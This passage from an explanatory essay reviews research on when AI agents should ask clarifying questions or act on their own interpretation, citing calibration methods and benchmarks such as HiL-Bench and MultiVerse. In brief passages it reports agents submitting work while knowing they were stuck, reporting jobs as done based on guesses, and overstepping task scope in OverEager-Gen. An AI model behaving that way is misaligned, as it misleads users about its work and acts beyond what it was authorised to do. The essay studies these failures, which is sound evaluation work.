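The literal reading and the probable meaning both have to pass this test. By the earlier estimate, $24.90 had a 91% chance of being a slip. Suppose 19 out of 20 owners who made this slip meant $249. Then $249 has an 86% chance of being right, and $24.90 has a 9% chance.

| Option | Average score if a wrong price loses 10 | Average score if a wrong price loses 100 |
|---|---|---|
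| List the desk at $24.90 | −8.2 | −90 |
| List the desk at $249 | 7.3 | −5 |
| Ask | 5 | 5 |

The agent should therefore correct the price when mistakes do little harm and ask the owner when they do a lot. The owner's other instruction, to list the display desk at $1, was 99% likely to be deliberate. Following it earns an average of 9.8 points in the first case and 8.9 in the second, so the agent should list the desk at $1 in both.

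An agent that uses a single threshold treats all mistakes as equally bad. But mistakenly listing a desk at $24.90 could lead to several sales at a loss, while mistakenly listing it at $249 might only delay a sale. An agent with this information should score each option separately.

### When the confidence is wrong

The threshold helps only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. In the red-square game, an interpreter that mistakes a random speaker for a perfectly careful one is certain that the speaker means the square but is right only two-thirds of the time. Acting then earns an average of 3.3 points if a mistake loses 10, and −26.7 if a mistake loses 100. Asking earns 5 in both cases. Raising the threshold to 95.5% doesn't make the interpreter ask, because it is 100% confident.

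Too little confidence does less harm than too much. With the higher penalty, asking an unnecessary question leaves the agent at most 5 points worse off than acting, while failing to ask a necessary one can leave it 105 points worse off. A designer who doubts an agent's calibration should therefore favour asking when mistakes carry a high penalty. Checking whether several generated answers agree isn't enough to show that a model is well calibrated, since it can misread an instruction the same way every time.

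What the agent is unsure about also matters. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the agent to rate its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1, separately from its confidence in its next action. A rating of 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they didn't state. If the rating reaches a set threshold, the agent must ask. This separation is useful because users can usually say what they want but often can't say whether a command will work. However, the rating still comes from the model, so it needs calibrating too.

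### How people decide

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) propose in *Act or Clarify?* that people ask when their expected regret is high. Expected regret is how much someone expects to lose by acting now instead of with full information. In the simple case above, it is (1 − c)(G + L), and asking whenever this is more than k gives the same threshold.

In the first experiment, 125 people chose how to answer questions such as a bar customer's "What drinks do you have?" When the bar had eight drinks, people were more likely to ask what the customer wanted if the customer was equally likely to want a cocktail or a soft drink than if one was almost certain. When the bar had only four drinks, this uncertainty made people more likely to list them all, but no more likely to ask.

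In the second experiment, 118 people rated how likely they would be to respond in various ways to instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Going from one possible cabinet to two raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, but a third cabinet raised it no further. Higher stakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, raised it by only about 4.5 points. People adjust for how bad a mistake would be, but in this experiment they responded much more to whether there was any doubt about what the speaker meant. Coding agents may respond to stakes even less, judging by Ji and colleagues' tests.

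### Planning for every possible goal

A single action can sometimes suit several goals, which makes a question unnecessary. Tan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that looks for such actions. They tested it in a simulated household and in a puzzle where a person wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors. CLIPS works in four steps:

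1. For each possible goal, it works out a joint plan for the person and the assistant.
2. It assumes that the person roughly follows the plan for their true goal and puts a few of the planned actions into words. A language model estimates how likely the person's words would be under each plan.
3. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the words with the person's movements, which gives each goal i a probability wᵢ.
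4. It estimates Qᵢ(a), the cost of reaching goal i if the assistant takes action a now, and chooses the action with the lowest average cost, Σᵢ wᵢ · Qᵢ(a).

In one puzzle, the person asks the assistant to unlock a red door, and there are two. Door 3 leads to both the blue gem and the green gem, but Door 2 doesn't, so CLIPS unlocks Door 3. This approach can differ from planning for the most likely goal, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the person wants the blue gem and a 40% chance that they want the green one. If the assistant opens Door 2, reaching the blue gem takes 5 steps and reaching the green gem takes 20. If it opens Door 3, reaching either gem takes 7. An assistant that planned only for the blue gem would open Door 2, which takes 11 steps on average, compared with 7 for Door 3.

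If the assistant asked first and then opened the better door, the journey would average 5.8 steps, not counting the question. A question that took as long as 3 steps would raise the average to 8.8, which is better than guessing blue but worse than opening Door 3. Asking is the best option only if it takes less than 1.2 steps.

In the puzzle, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 74%, compared with 55% for a version that used only the person's words and 31% for one that used only their movements. Two assistants that followed the instruction literally took about 1.5 times as many steps as CLIPS. CLIPS's choices of which keys and doors to help with correlated at 0.96 with the average choices of 100 people.

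These comparisons support combining words with movements. They don't isolate the benefit of planning for every goal, because no other assistant had the same beliefs as CLIPS while planning only for the most likely goal. The simulated person also planned jointly with the assistant, as CLIPS assumes people do.

CLIPS must not treat its own behaviour as evidence about the person. If it had stood still so far and assumed the person had planned for that, it might conclude that the person didn't need help. It also can't ask questions. Its averaging works as if the goal will become clear after the next step, so an action that only gathers information would never seem worthwhile. Tan and colleagues suggest extending CLIPS so that its planning accounts for what it might learn.

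### Keeping every reading that might be right

CLIPS needs its probabilities to be roughly correct. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, provides a guarantee even when a model's probabilities are poor. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it to decide when a robot should ask. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one.

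1. The designers collect scenarios in which they know the right action. For each one, a language model proposes four actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability.
2. The designers score each scenario as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate, ε, and sort the N scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off, q, is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
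4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If only one option remains, the robot acts on it. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose there are 19 scenarios and ε is 10%, so the cut-off is the 18th score. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 30%, the robot keeps both and asks.

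The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to be in any of the 20 positions when all the scores are sorted together. In 18 of those positions it is no higher than the cut-off, so at least 90% of the time the options the robot keeps include the right action. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though a worse model leads to more questions. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot needed help in 67% of scenarios with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5.

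Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration scenarios. In one experiment, a real robot arm sorted food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It succeeded in 74% of trials and asked for help at 58% of steps. A simpler method that ranked options by the model's raw confidence needed help at 72% of steps to succeed about as often. Without help, the success rate was 38%. In the kitchen test, the robot with PaLM 2 chose a right action 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks, because it sometimes made mistakes in carrying out the action, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

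### When a new speaker breaks the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that new scenarios come from the same source as the calibration scenarios, and a new speaker can break this assumption. Suppose that designers calibrate a robot for the red-square game with careful speakers, who say "red" only for the square. The robot's model gives the square a probability of 90% after "red" and the triangle 100% after "triangle". The scores are therefore 0.1 and 0, which puts the cut-off at 0.1, so the robot keeps only options with a probability of at least 90%. That always leaves exactly one option, so the robot never asks. With a speaker who picks true words at random, it is right only 75% of the time overall and 67% of the time after "red".

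Calibrating with both kinds of speaker doesn't necessarily solve this. If four speakers in five are careful and the fifth picks words at random, the robot is right 95% of the time without ever asking. That meets a 90% target, but the robot is wrong one time in four with the careless speaker. The guarantee applies to the average over all scenarios, so a designer who wants to protect each kind of speaker has to calibrate for each kind separately.

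Ren and colleagues also assume that people answer the robot's questions accurately. With a single ε for all errors, a robot would be no more likely to ask when a metal bowl could start a fire than when the wrong bowl would only be inconvenient. Following the ask-or-act threshold would require a smaller ε for dangerous actions.

### How often agents ask when they need to

Agents can ask useful questions when told to. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write vaguer summaries of 500 real software issues. Coding agents worked from the full issue, from the summary alone, or from the summary with instructions to question a simulated user who had the full issue. Asking questions raised the success rate by up to 74% relative to the summary alone. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issue, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%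 of its own.

Deciding whether to ask was harder. In another test, the agents received either a full issue or a summary and could ask questions during their first three turns. A neutral prompt said they could ask if anything was unclear, while a strong prompt said asking was critical to success.

| Model | Summaries without a question, neutral prompt | Full issues with a question, neutral prompt | Summaries without a question, strong prompt | Full issues with a question, strong prompt |
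|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The strong prompt made Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama ask more often, both when something was missing and when nothing was. Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds. These models are all from 2025 or earlier.

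One way to improve this judgement is to separate it from the coding. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, built a multi-agent system that separates finding missing information from writing code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 69.4% of vague versions of the same kind of issue, compared with 61.2% for a single agent, and it asked fewer questions on simple tasks. But *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that this approach often misses necessary questions. The rival method looks for questions whose answers would change how the code behaves, and it did better on a different benchmark with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

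An agent may also discover only while working that information is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks. Each had three to five gaps, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick". Unlike in TiGanEval, the agent couldn't find the answers in the project and had to ask a simulated person. The table shows how many tasks each model solved within three attempts when it was given all the information and when it could ask for it.

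| Model | Database tasks, information provided | Database tasks, had to ask | Database gaps resolved | Software tasks, information provided | Software tasks, had to ask | Software gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
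| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

The all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the drop, since an agent with a 61% chance of resolving each gap would resolve all four in a task only about 14% of the time. But most models resolved far fewer than 61% of the gaps. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed that something was missing but failed to act on it. In 45% of the cases where it failed to do what the task required, it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

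Asking everything at the start wouldn't have helped much. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in a database task when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it had just the written description.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a bonus at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Ignoring the bonus, a question raises the expected score if it has more than a 25% chance of being about a real gap. After training, the model asked more relevant questions, found more gaps and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. But the rewards don't depend on how much harm a wrong guess would do, so they don't train a model to ask more readily when the stakes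 are high.

### Attempts that never reach the user

Newer models ask more often, but they differ widely. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on everyday tasks across simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. In 100 of the tasks, the agent needed something only the user knew, such as a new time for a family dinner. The prompt told agents to search the apps and ask for anything they couldn't find there. Each model tried each of these tasks three times with each of five harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent), for 18,000 attempts in total.

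In 29.5% of these attempts, the agent finished without a reply from the user. Only 4.7% of those succeeded, usually because a default choice happened to be right or other information pointed to the answer. When the user replied, 50.5% succeeded. The share of attempts with a reply ranged from 47.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 96.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

The designers kept only tasks that a strong model had failed without guidance, and they intended the tasks to be hard because they require consulting the user, so the 29.5% doesn't estimate how often agents fail to ask in everyday use. The gap in success rates doesn't measure the effect of asking either, since the models that asked more may also be better at the rest of the task.

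A reply also doesn't prove that the agent asked a useful question. In a sample of 30 first messages from Claude Fable 5, only 22 requested the missing information. Some of the others reported that the job was done, based on a guess. The harness can also affect whether a model asks. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 150 tool calls in one harness searching for information that only the user had, but asked the user in a simpler harness.

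### What a question costs the user

Each question interrupts the user and delays the work, and an agent that runs overnight may wait hours for an answer. To account for this, Trinh and colleagues penalize irrelevant questions in their main score, Ask-F1, which is the harmonic mean of the share of questions that were relevant and the share of gaps that the agent resolved. An agent that resolved four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, 8% of them relevant, would score 14.5%. Tsvilodub and colleagues add that asking a superior can make someone look incompetent.

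An agent can ask the user fewer questions by looking for answers first. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code and then asked an average of 4 questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder asked an average of 6 straight away, including some it could have answered from the code, and gained only slightly more information than Sonnet.

Sometimes the user can't answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that the person reporting a problem wouldn't know. If the user can answer with probability r, and the agent otherwise acts on its best guess, the threshold becomes

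c > 1 − k/(r(G + L))

Suppose an agent gains 10 points for acting correctly, loses 10 for acting wrongly, and loses 5 for asking a question. If the user can always answer, the agent should act without asking only when it is more than 75% confident. If the user can answer only half the time, that threshold falls to 50%. A wrong answer from the user is worse than none, because it can make the agent confident in a mistake. The simulated users in these tests mostly give accurate answers or say that they don't know, so this problem rarely comes up. *Drift-Bench* (2026) tests clarification with faulty requests and users who have different personas.

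Models also ask questions out of habit. Claude Haiku 3.5 used the same three-question template regardless of the task. Before asking, an agent could check whether any plausible answer would change what it does next. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* applies a similar idea in training by rewarding questions for reducing uncertainty about the user's goal rather than for sounding fluent or polite.

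Users can also say when they want the agent to ask questions and when they want it to proceed without asking. In *MultiVerse*, such instructions were among the three kinds that models broke most often on average, but GPT-6 Astra failed only 1.1% of the checks.

### Cheaper ways to handle doubt

If an agent can cover every plausible reading, it doesn't have to choose between them. The people who listed all four drinks did this, and so does an assistant that gives several synonyms for "happy" instead of one. This becomes less practical as the number of readings grows, and it rarely works for actions. For example, a desk can't have two prices.

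An agent can often choose an action that is easy to undo. Suppose it is 85% sure a folder is junk. Deleting a junk folder or moving it to the trash earns 10 points, deleting the wrong folder loses 100, and moving the wrong folder to the trash loses only 10. Deleting then averages −6.5 points, asking earns 5, and moving the folder averages 7. This assumes that moving the folder is as useful as deleting it. If the user wants to free up disk space, moving it doesn't help until someone empties the trash.

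An agent can also act and state its assumption, for example by telling the shop owner, "I listed the desk at $249 because $24.90 looked like a slip." Suppose a wrong guess loses 100 points, but the user catches four in five early enough to cut the loss to 10. A wrong guess then loses 28 points on average, and the threshold for acting falls from 95.5% to about 87%. The simulated user in *MultiVerse* can correct a wrong value if the agent hasn't acted on it or can still change the result. Yang and colleagues don't report how often such corrections kept an attempt from failing.

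A preview lets the user check the result before anything happens and catch mistakes that the agent never suspected. An overconfident agent won't ask about a price of $24.90, but an owner who sees it in a draft listing may notice the misplaced decimal point. None of these benchmarks measures how previews or reversible steps compare with questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe a related approach in which users approve tests before a model writes the code. They consider it effective but warn that it can burden users. An owner approving fifty listings a day, for example, may stop reading them.

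## Testing whether an interpreter infers too much

Before users stop checking an agent's work, its designers need to know how often it acts on meanings nobody intended. Many tests of pragmatic understanding don't measure this, because every item has an implied meaning to find. Suppose a test consists of 100 remarks that each imply a request, and a system earns a point for every request it recognises. A system that treats every remark as a request, regardless of its content, would score 100%.

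Real models can come close to this. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition*, tested whether models infer "not all" from sentences with "some", such as "Some places nail them for tax." Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B gave the expected answer for every item even when the prompt left the sentence out. This is unsurprising, since a claim that not all places do something is nearly always true, but it means a perfect score on these items is no evidence that a model inferred anything from the word "some".

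### Two error rates

A test needs items with an implied meaning and items without one, and a separate error rate for each:

Missed-inference rate = missed inferences / items where the words and context support an inference

Unwarranted-inference rate = unwarranted inferences / items where they don't

The first measures under-interpretation and the second over-interpretation. The systems in this table are invented, and each has judged 100 remarks that imply a request and 100 that don't.

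| Invented system | Missed inferences | Unwarranted inferences | Accuracy on all 200 remarks | Accuracy on remarks that imply a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 5 | 35 | 80% | 95% |
| Cautious | 35 | 5 | 80% | 65% |
| Always infers | 0 | 100 | 50% | 100% |

The eager and cautious systems are equally accurate overall, but only because half of the remarks imply a request. If one remark in ten implied a request, the eager system would be right 68% of the time and the cautious one 92%. When the eager system flagged a request, it would be right only 23% of the time, compared with 59% for the cautious system.

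A system can also recognise that a remark implies something but infer the wrong thing. It has then missed one meaning and added another, so a test should record which wrong answer the system chose. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, do this for eight models in English and Mandarin. With longer dialogues from television comedies, literal readings made up a larger share of the models' errors than of people's. The items behind this comparison call for a non-literal reading, so they don't test whether a model reads too much into plain remarks. A model that is too literal about jokes could still treat ordinary questions as orders.

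### The same question in different contexts

The test in *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) can reveal over-interpretation because the ordinary reading is always one of the options. It keeps a question's wording fixed and changes the situation. When a stern father asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is playing a game, he is telling her to stop and do it. When a panicked student asks classmates the same question, the student is admitting to not having finished. A system that always reads the question the same way will therefore do badly.

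They constructed the items in five steps:

1. They chose 30 everyday questions and had GPT-4o expand them to 300, each with a default reading that applies when there is no context.
2. For each question, they ranked other intents, such as scolding, offering or apologising, by how far they were from the default reading.
3. GPT-4o wrote three contexts for each suitable intent, along with what the speaker would be implying. It could decline if the question could never serve that intent.
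4. Each item offered five readings: the one written for its context, the default, and three written for other contexts.
5. Five people judged each item, from a pool of 62. Arai and Ren kept the 819 items on which at least four of the five agreed, and treated the reading those people chose as correct, even if GPT-4o had intended another.

They then tested twelve models on 400 of the harder items, with and without a request to explain the answer.

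| Model | Answer only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 56% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 56% | 57% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 45% | 43% |
| Average person | 88% | not tested |

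The gap between people and models is partly due to how Arai and Ren selected the items. If the human average comes from the same people who set the answers, it can't be below 80%, because at least four in five of them agreed on every item. The hard items also include many on which people had disagreed with a model or with the reading GPT-4o intended. People chose GPT-4o's intended reading on only 27% of the hard items, against 94% of the rest, so any model that interprets context as GPT-4o does will fail most of the hard items. GPT-4o scored about 82% on the full set of 819 items. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier.

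Arai and Ren describe two patterns in the errors. In the first, models attribute bad intent where people read charitably. In one example, a confident older sibling asks a younger one struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a kind offer, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself", apparently because of the word "confidently".

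In the second, models rely too much on one detail. A parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People thought the parent wanted the volume down. A model interpreted the question as an apology for not having considered the child's love of music. A sheepish look fits an apology, but someone might also look sheepish when asking a favour of a person whose request they had ignored.

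Both mistakes could affect what an agent does. If a developer asks "Why did you delete that function?", an agent that interprets this as a rebuke may restore the function when the developer only wanted to know the reason. Arai and Ren give examples of the two patterns but no counts, so it isn't clear how common either is. Their published scores combine the two kinds of error, but their data could also provide a rate for each. Rejecting the default reading when people chose it would count as an unwarranted inference, and choosing it when people didn't would count as a missed one.

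### Whether a majority knows what the speaker meant

The speakers in DRInQ are fictional, so nobody can ask them what they meant. The majority interpretation among readers is a reasonable substitute, since a pragmatic speaker chooses words based on what listeners will infer. However, the majority is often wrong about what real speakers meant.

For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users to supply their own tweets and say which were sarcastic. Three other people then judged some of the tweets, and the majority decided the label. The majority missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets (30%) and saw sarcasm in 50 of the 372 others (13%), so 45% of the 111 tweets it called sarcastic were not meant that way. If a test used the majority's labels as its answer key, an interpreter that always knew what the author meant would score only 83%, and would appear to have missed 50 cases of sarcasm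 and invented 26.

Emotions are no easier for outsiders to judge. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared authors' emotion labels for 729 of their own social media posts with the majority labels of other people and of language models. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models generally did better than the human readers, so when a model disagrees with a human majority, the model may be closer to the author's own label. Readers who shared the author's age group, gender and race also did better than those who didn't. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) also found weak agreement, about 0.21, between participants' own emotion labels and outsiders' labels in customer-service conversations.

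These studies give a good reason to ask speakers what they meant, preferably when they write the message, even though sarcasm and emotion aren't instructions and strangers reading an isolated post know less than an assistant that can see a user's files. But the speaker's answer isn't a fair standard by itself either. An interpreter that took no action made no mistake if the speaker meant a remark as a request but nothing in the words or context suggested it.

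An interpreter needs to estimate how often people who say certain words in a certain situation mean a particular thing. If 60% of them mean a remark as a request, the interpreter should be 60% confident that it is one, and may need to ask. A test that keeps only items with strong agreement removes these cases. About a fifth of DRInQ's items failed the four-out-of-five rule. A better test would keep such items, record what many speakers meant, and compare the interpreter's confidence with the proportion who meant each thing.

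### What a model represents and what it does

In DRInQ, models choose an interpretation, but an agent also has to act on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) examines this gap in small open models, using messages from people who share something they have made. Some want it recognised as an accomplishment, and others want it evaluated. The final message is identical ("Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."), and only the sentence before it differs, indicating, for instance, that the sender is proud of the work or would rather hear the flaws now.

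Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell the two intents apart just before the model replies. He tested it on wordings it hadn't seen, to rule out memorised phrases. The probe was 100% accurate on all six models in the main comparison, while a classifier that used only the words performed at chance.

In a harder version, the sender never states a preference, so it has to be inferred from what the piece is for. A birthday present for their mother suggests that the sender wants appreciation, and a portfolio piece suggests they want scrutiny. The probe identified the intent 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the classifier that used only the words.

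The behavioural test was whether models held back feedback from senders who had signalled that they wanted recognition. Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did so only 57% to 65% of the time, while the other three did so 82% to 93% of the time. The probe could detect the intent equally well in all six models, so the gap between encoding the intent and acting on it depends on the model.

Kwon also changed the behaviour by adding a direction related to the probe to a model's activations. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate from 65% to 98%, compared with 93% when a prompt stated the intent explicitly. But the same change reduced how often both smaller Qwen models gave feedback to people who had asked for it, from 77% and 80% to 7% and 12%. The change would have looked like a near-complete success in a test that included only senders who wanted recognition.

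The behavioural evidence is weaker when the intent is only implied. Kwon found a smaller and less consistent gap in these cases, partly because a story about a birthday present encourages a warm reply anyway. In a further test, senders implied that they wanted either support or practical help. The probe was right 71% to 86% of the time, but models offered solutions only slightly more often to senders who wanted practical help. Adding the learned direction worked no better than adding random ones, so this test doesn't show that the models inferred what senders wanted but failed to act on it. A probe also learns from labelled examples, so it can extract information that the model never uses to infer what the sender wants.

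In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in simulated grid worlds, where agents often represented relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. Neither study shows how large the gap is in the strongest current models, whose activations outsiders can't inspect.

Outsiders can still compare what those models say with what they do. *DelegationBench* (2026) presented models with 48 scenarios in two ways. In one, the model judged whether an agent should take a proposed action or ask the user first. In the other, the model was the agent and had tools. Every model asked less often when acting as the agent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of its runs with a question, and Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 40.0% to 6.7%. Some of the drop could be sensible, since an agent with tools may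 be able to look up the answer. But the models that most often approved the proposed action weren't the ones that most often took it, so the judgements were a poor guide even to which models were more cautious.

An agent can therefore pass a test of stated judgements and still over-interpret in practice. Comparing its stated judgements with its actions also helps to locate the fault. If an agent's stated judgement is that the user only wanted an explanation, but it edits the file anyway, improving its model of the speaker is unlikely to help, because it had already interpreted the request correctly.

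### A test procedure

Suppose a company wants to test how its file-management agent handles possible hints. A user writes, "The 2023 reports are taking up a lot of space," which may be a hint to move them to the archive. The test could have six steps.

1. **Pair each item with one where the inference is cancelled.** In the second version, the user adds, "but the auditors are still working on them." An agent that treats every complaint as a request will pass the first version and fail the second, which makes its unwarranted inferences visible. There should also be a version with an irrelevant addition, such as "and the office is closed on Friday", to catch an agent that backs off whenever the user keeps talking.

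Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues built a set of 271 implied meanings, each paired with text that cancels it. On natural conversations, the best model both drew the inference and became less confident after the cancellation in 40% of cases, compared with 72% for people. Its confidence fell after 84% of the cancellations, so most of its failures were missed inferences. But any fall counted, even one from 99% to 98%, and an agent that is 98% confident in an inference will probably still act on it. The company should therefore check whether the agent leaves the reports alone, rather than whether its confidence falls.

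2. **Vary the speaker and hold the words fixed.** One user's earlier messages could show that they always hint when they want something done, and another's that they often just complain. The right response to the same sentence then differs. Without this step, an agent with one fixed assumption about everybody could do well if the assumption happened to suit the test. Bila and colleagues used this design with Pia and Lisa. The evidence should come from past exchanges, because a label such as "careless speaker" would do the agent's work for it.

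3. **Include a fully specified control.** Here the user writes, "Move the 2023 reports to the archive." If the agent succeeds 70% of the time with this instruction and 65% of the time with the hint, most of its failures have nothing to do with interpretation. TiGanEval, by Liu and colleagues, has such a control for every task. The control can reveal over-interpretation too, for instance if the agent deletes the reports after the user has plainly told it to move them.

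4. **Score actions as well as answers.** The company should record what happens to the files, and ask in a separate run what the user wanted. Kwon's results and *DelegationBench* show why neither measure can replace the other. The runs need to be separate because a question about the user's intent may prompt the agent to consider something it would otherwise have overlooked.

5. **Weight errors by harm.** If an unwarranted inference is ten times as harmful as a missed one, the invented eager system has a total harm of 355 and the cautious system 85, although their accuracy is the same. If a missed inference is ten times as harmful, the totals are reversed. Qu and colleagues already grade out-of-scope actions by severity in OverEager-Gen. The company should publish the unweighted rates as well, since others may disagree with its weights. It also needs many runs to rule out rare disasters.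 If no reports disappear in 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be about 3%.

6. **Keep cues about the right answer out of the prompt.** An instruction such as "do only what the user has authorised" tests whether the agent can follow that instruction, not whether it can work out the limits itself. In OverEager-Gen, removing such a statement sometimes made agents overstep much more often. Hints can also backfire. When Kwon told Qwen2.5-3B to consider what the person was looking for, the share of senders who got the recognition they wanted fell from 65% to 45%.

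Even a list of possible answers is a cue, because it may contain a meaning the agent would never have thought of. The test should include anything the user would naturally say, such as the remark about the auditors. If the deployed agent will always have an instruction about scope, the company should run the test with and without it to find out how much of the agent's restraint depends on that instruction.
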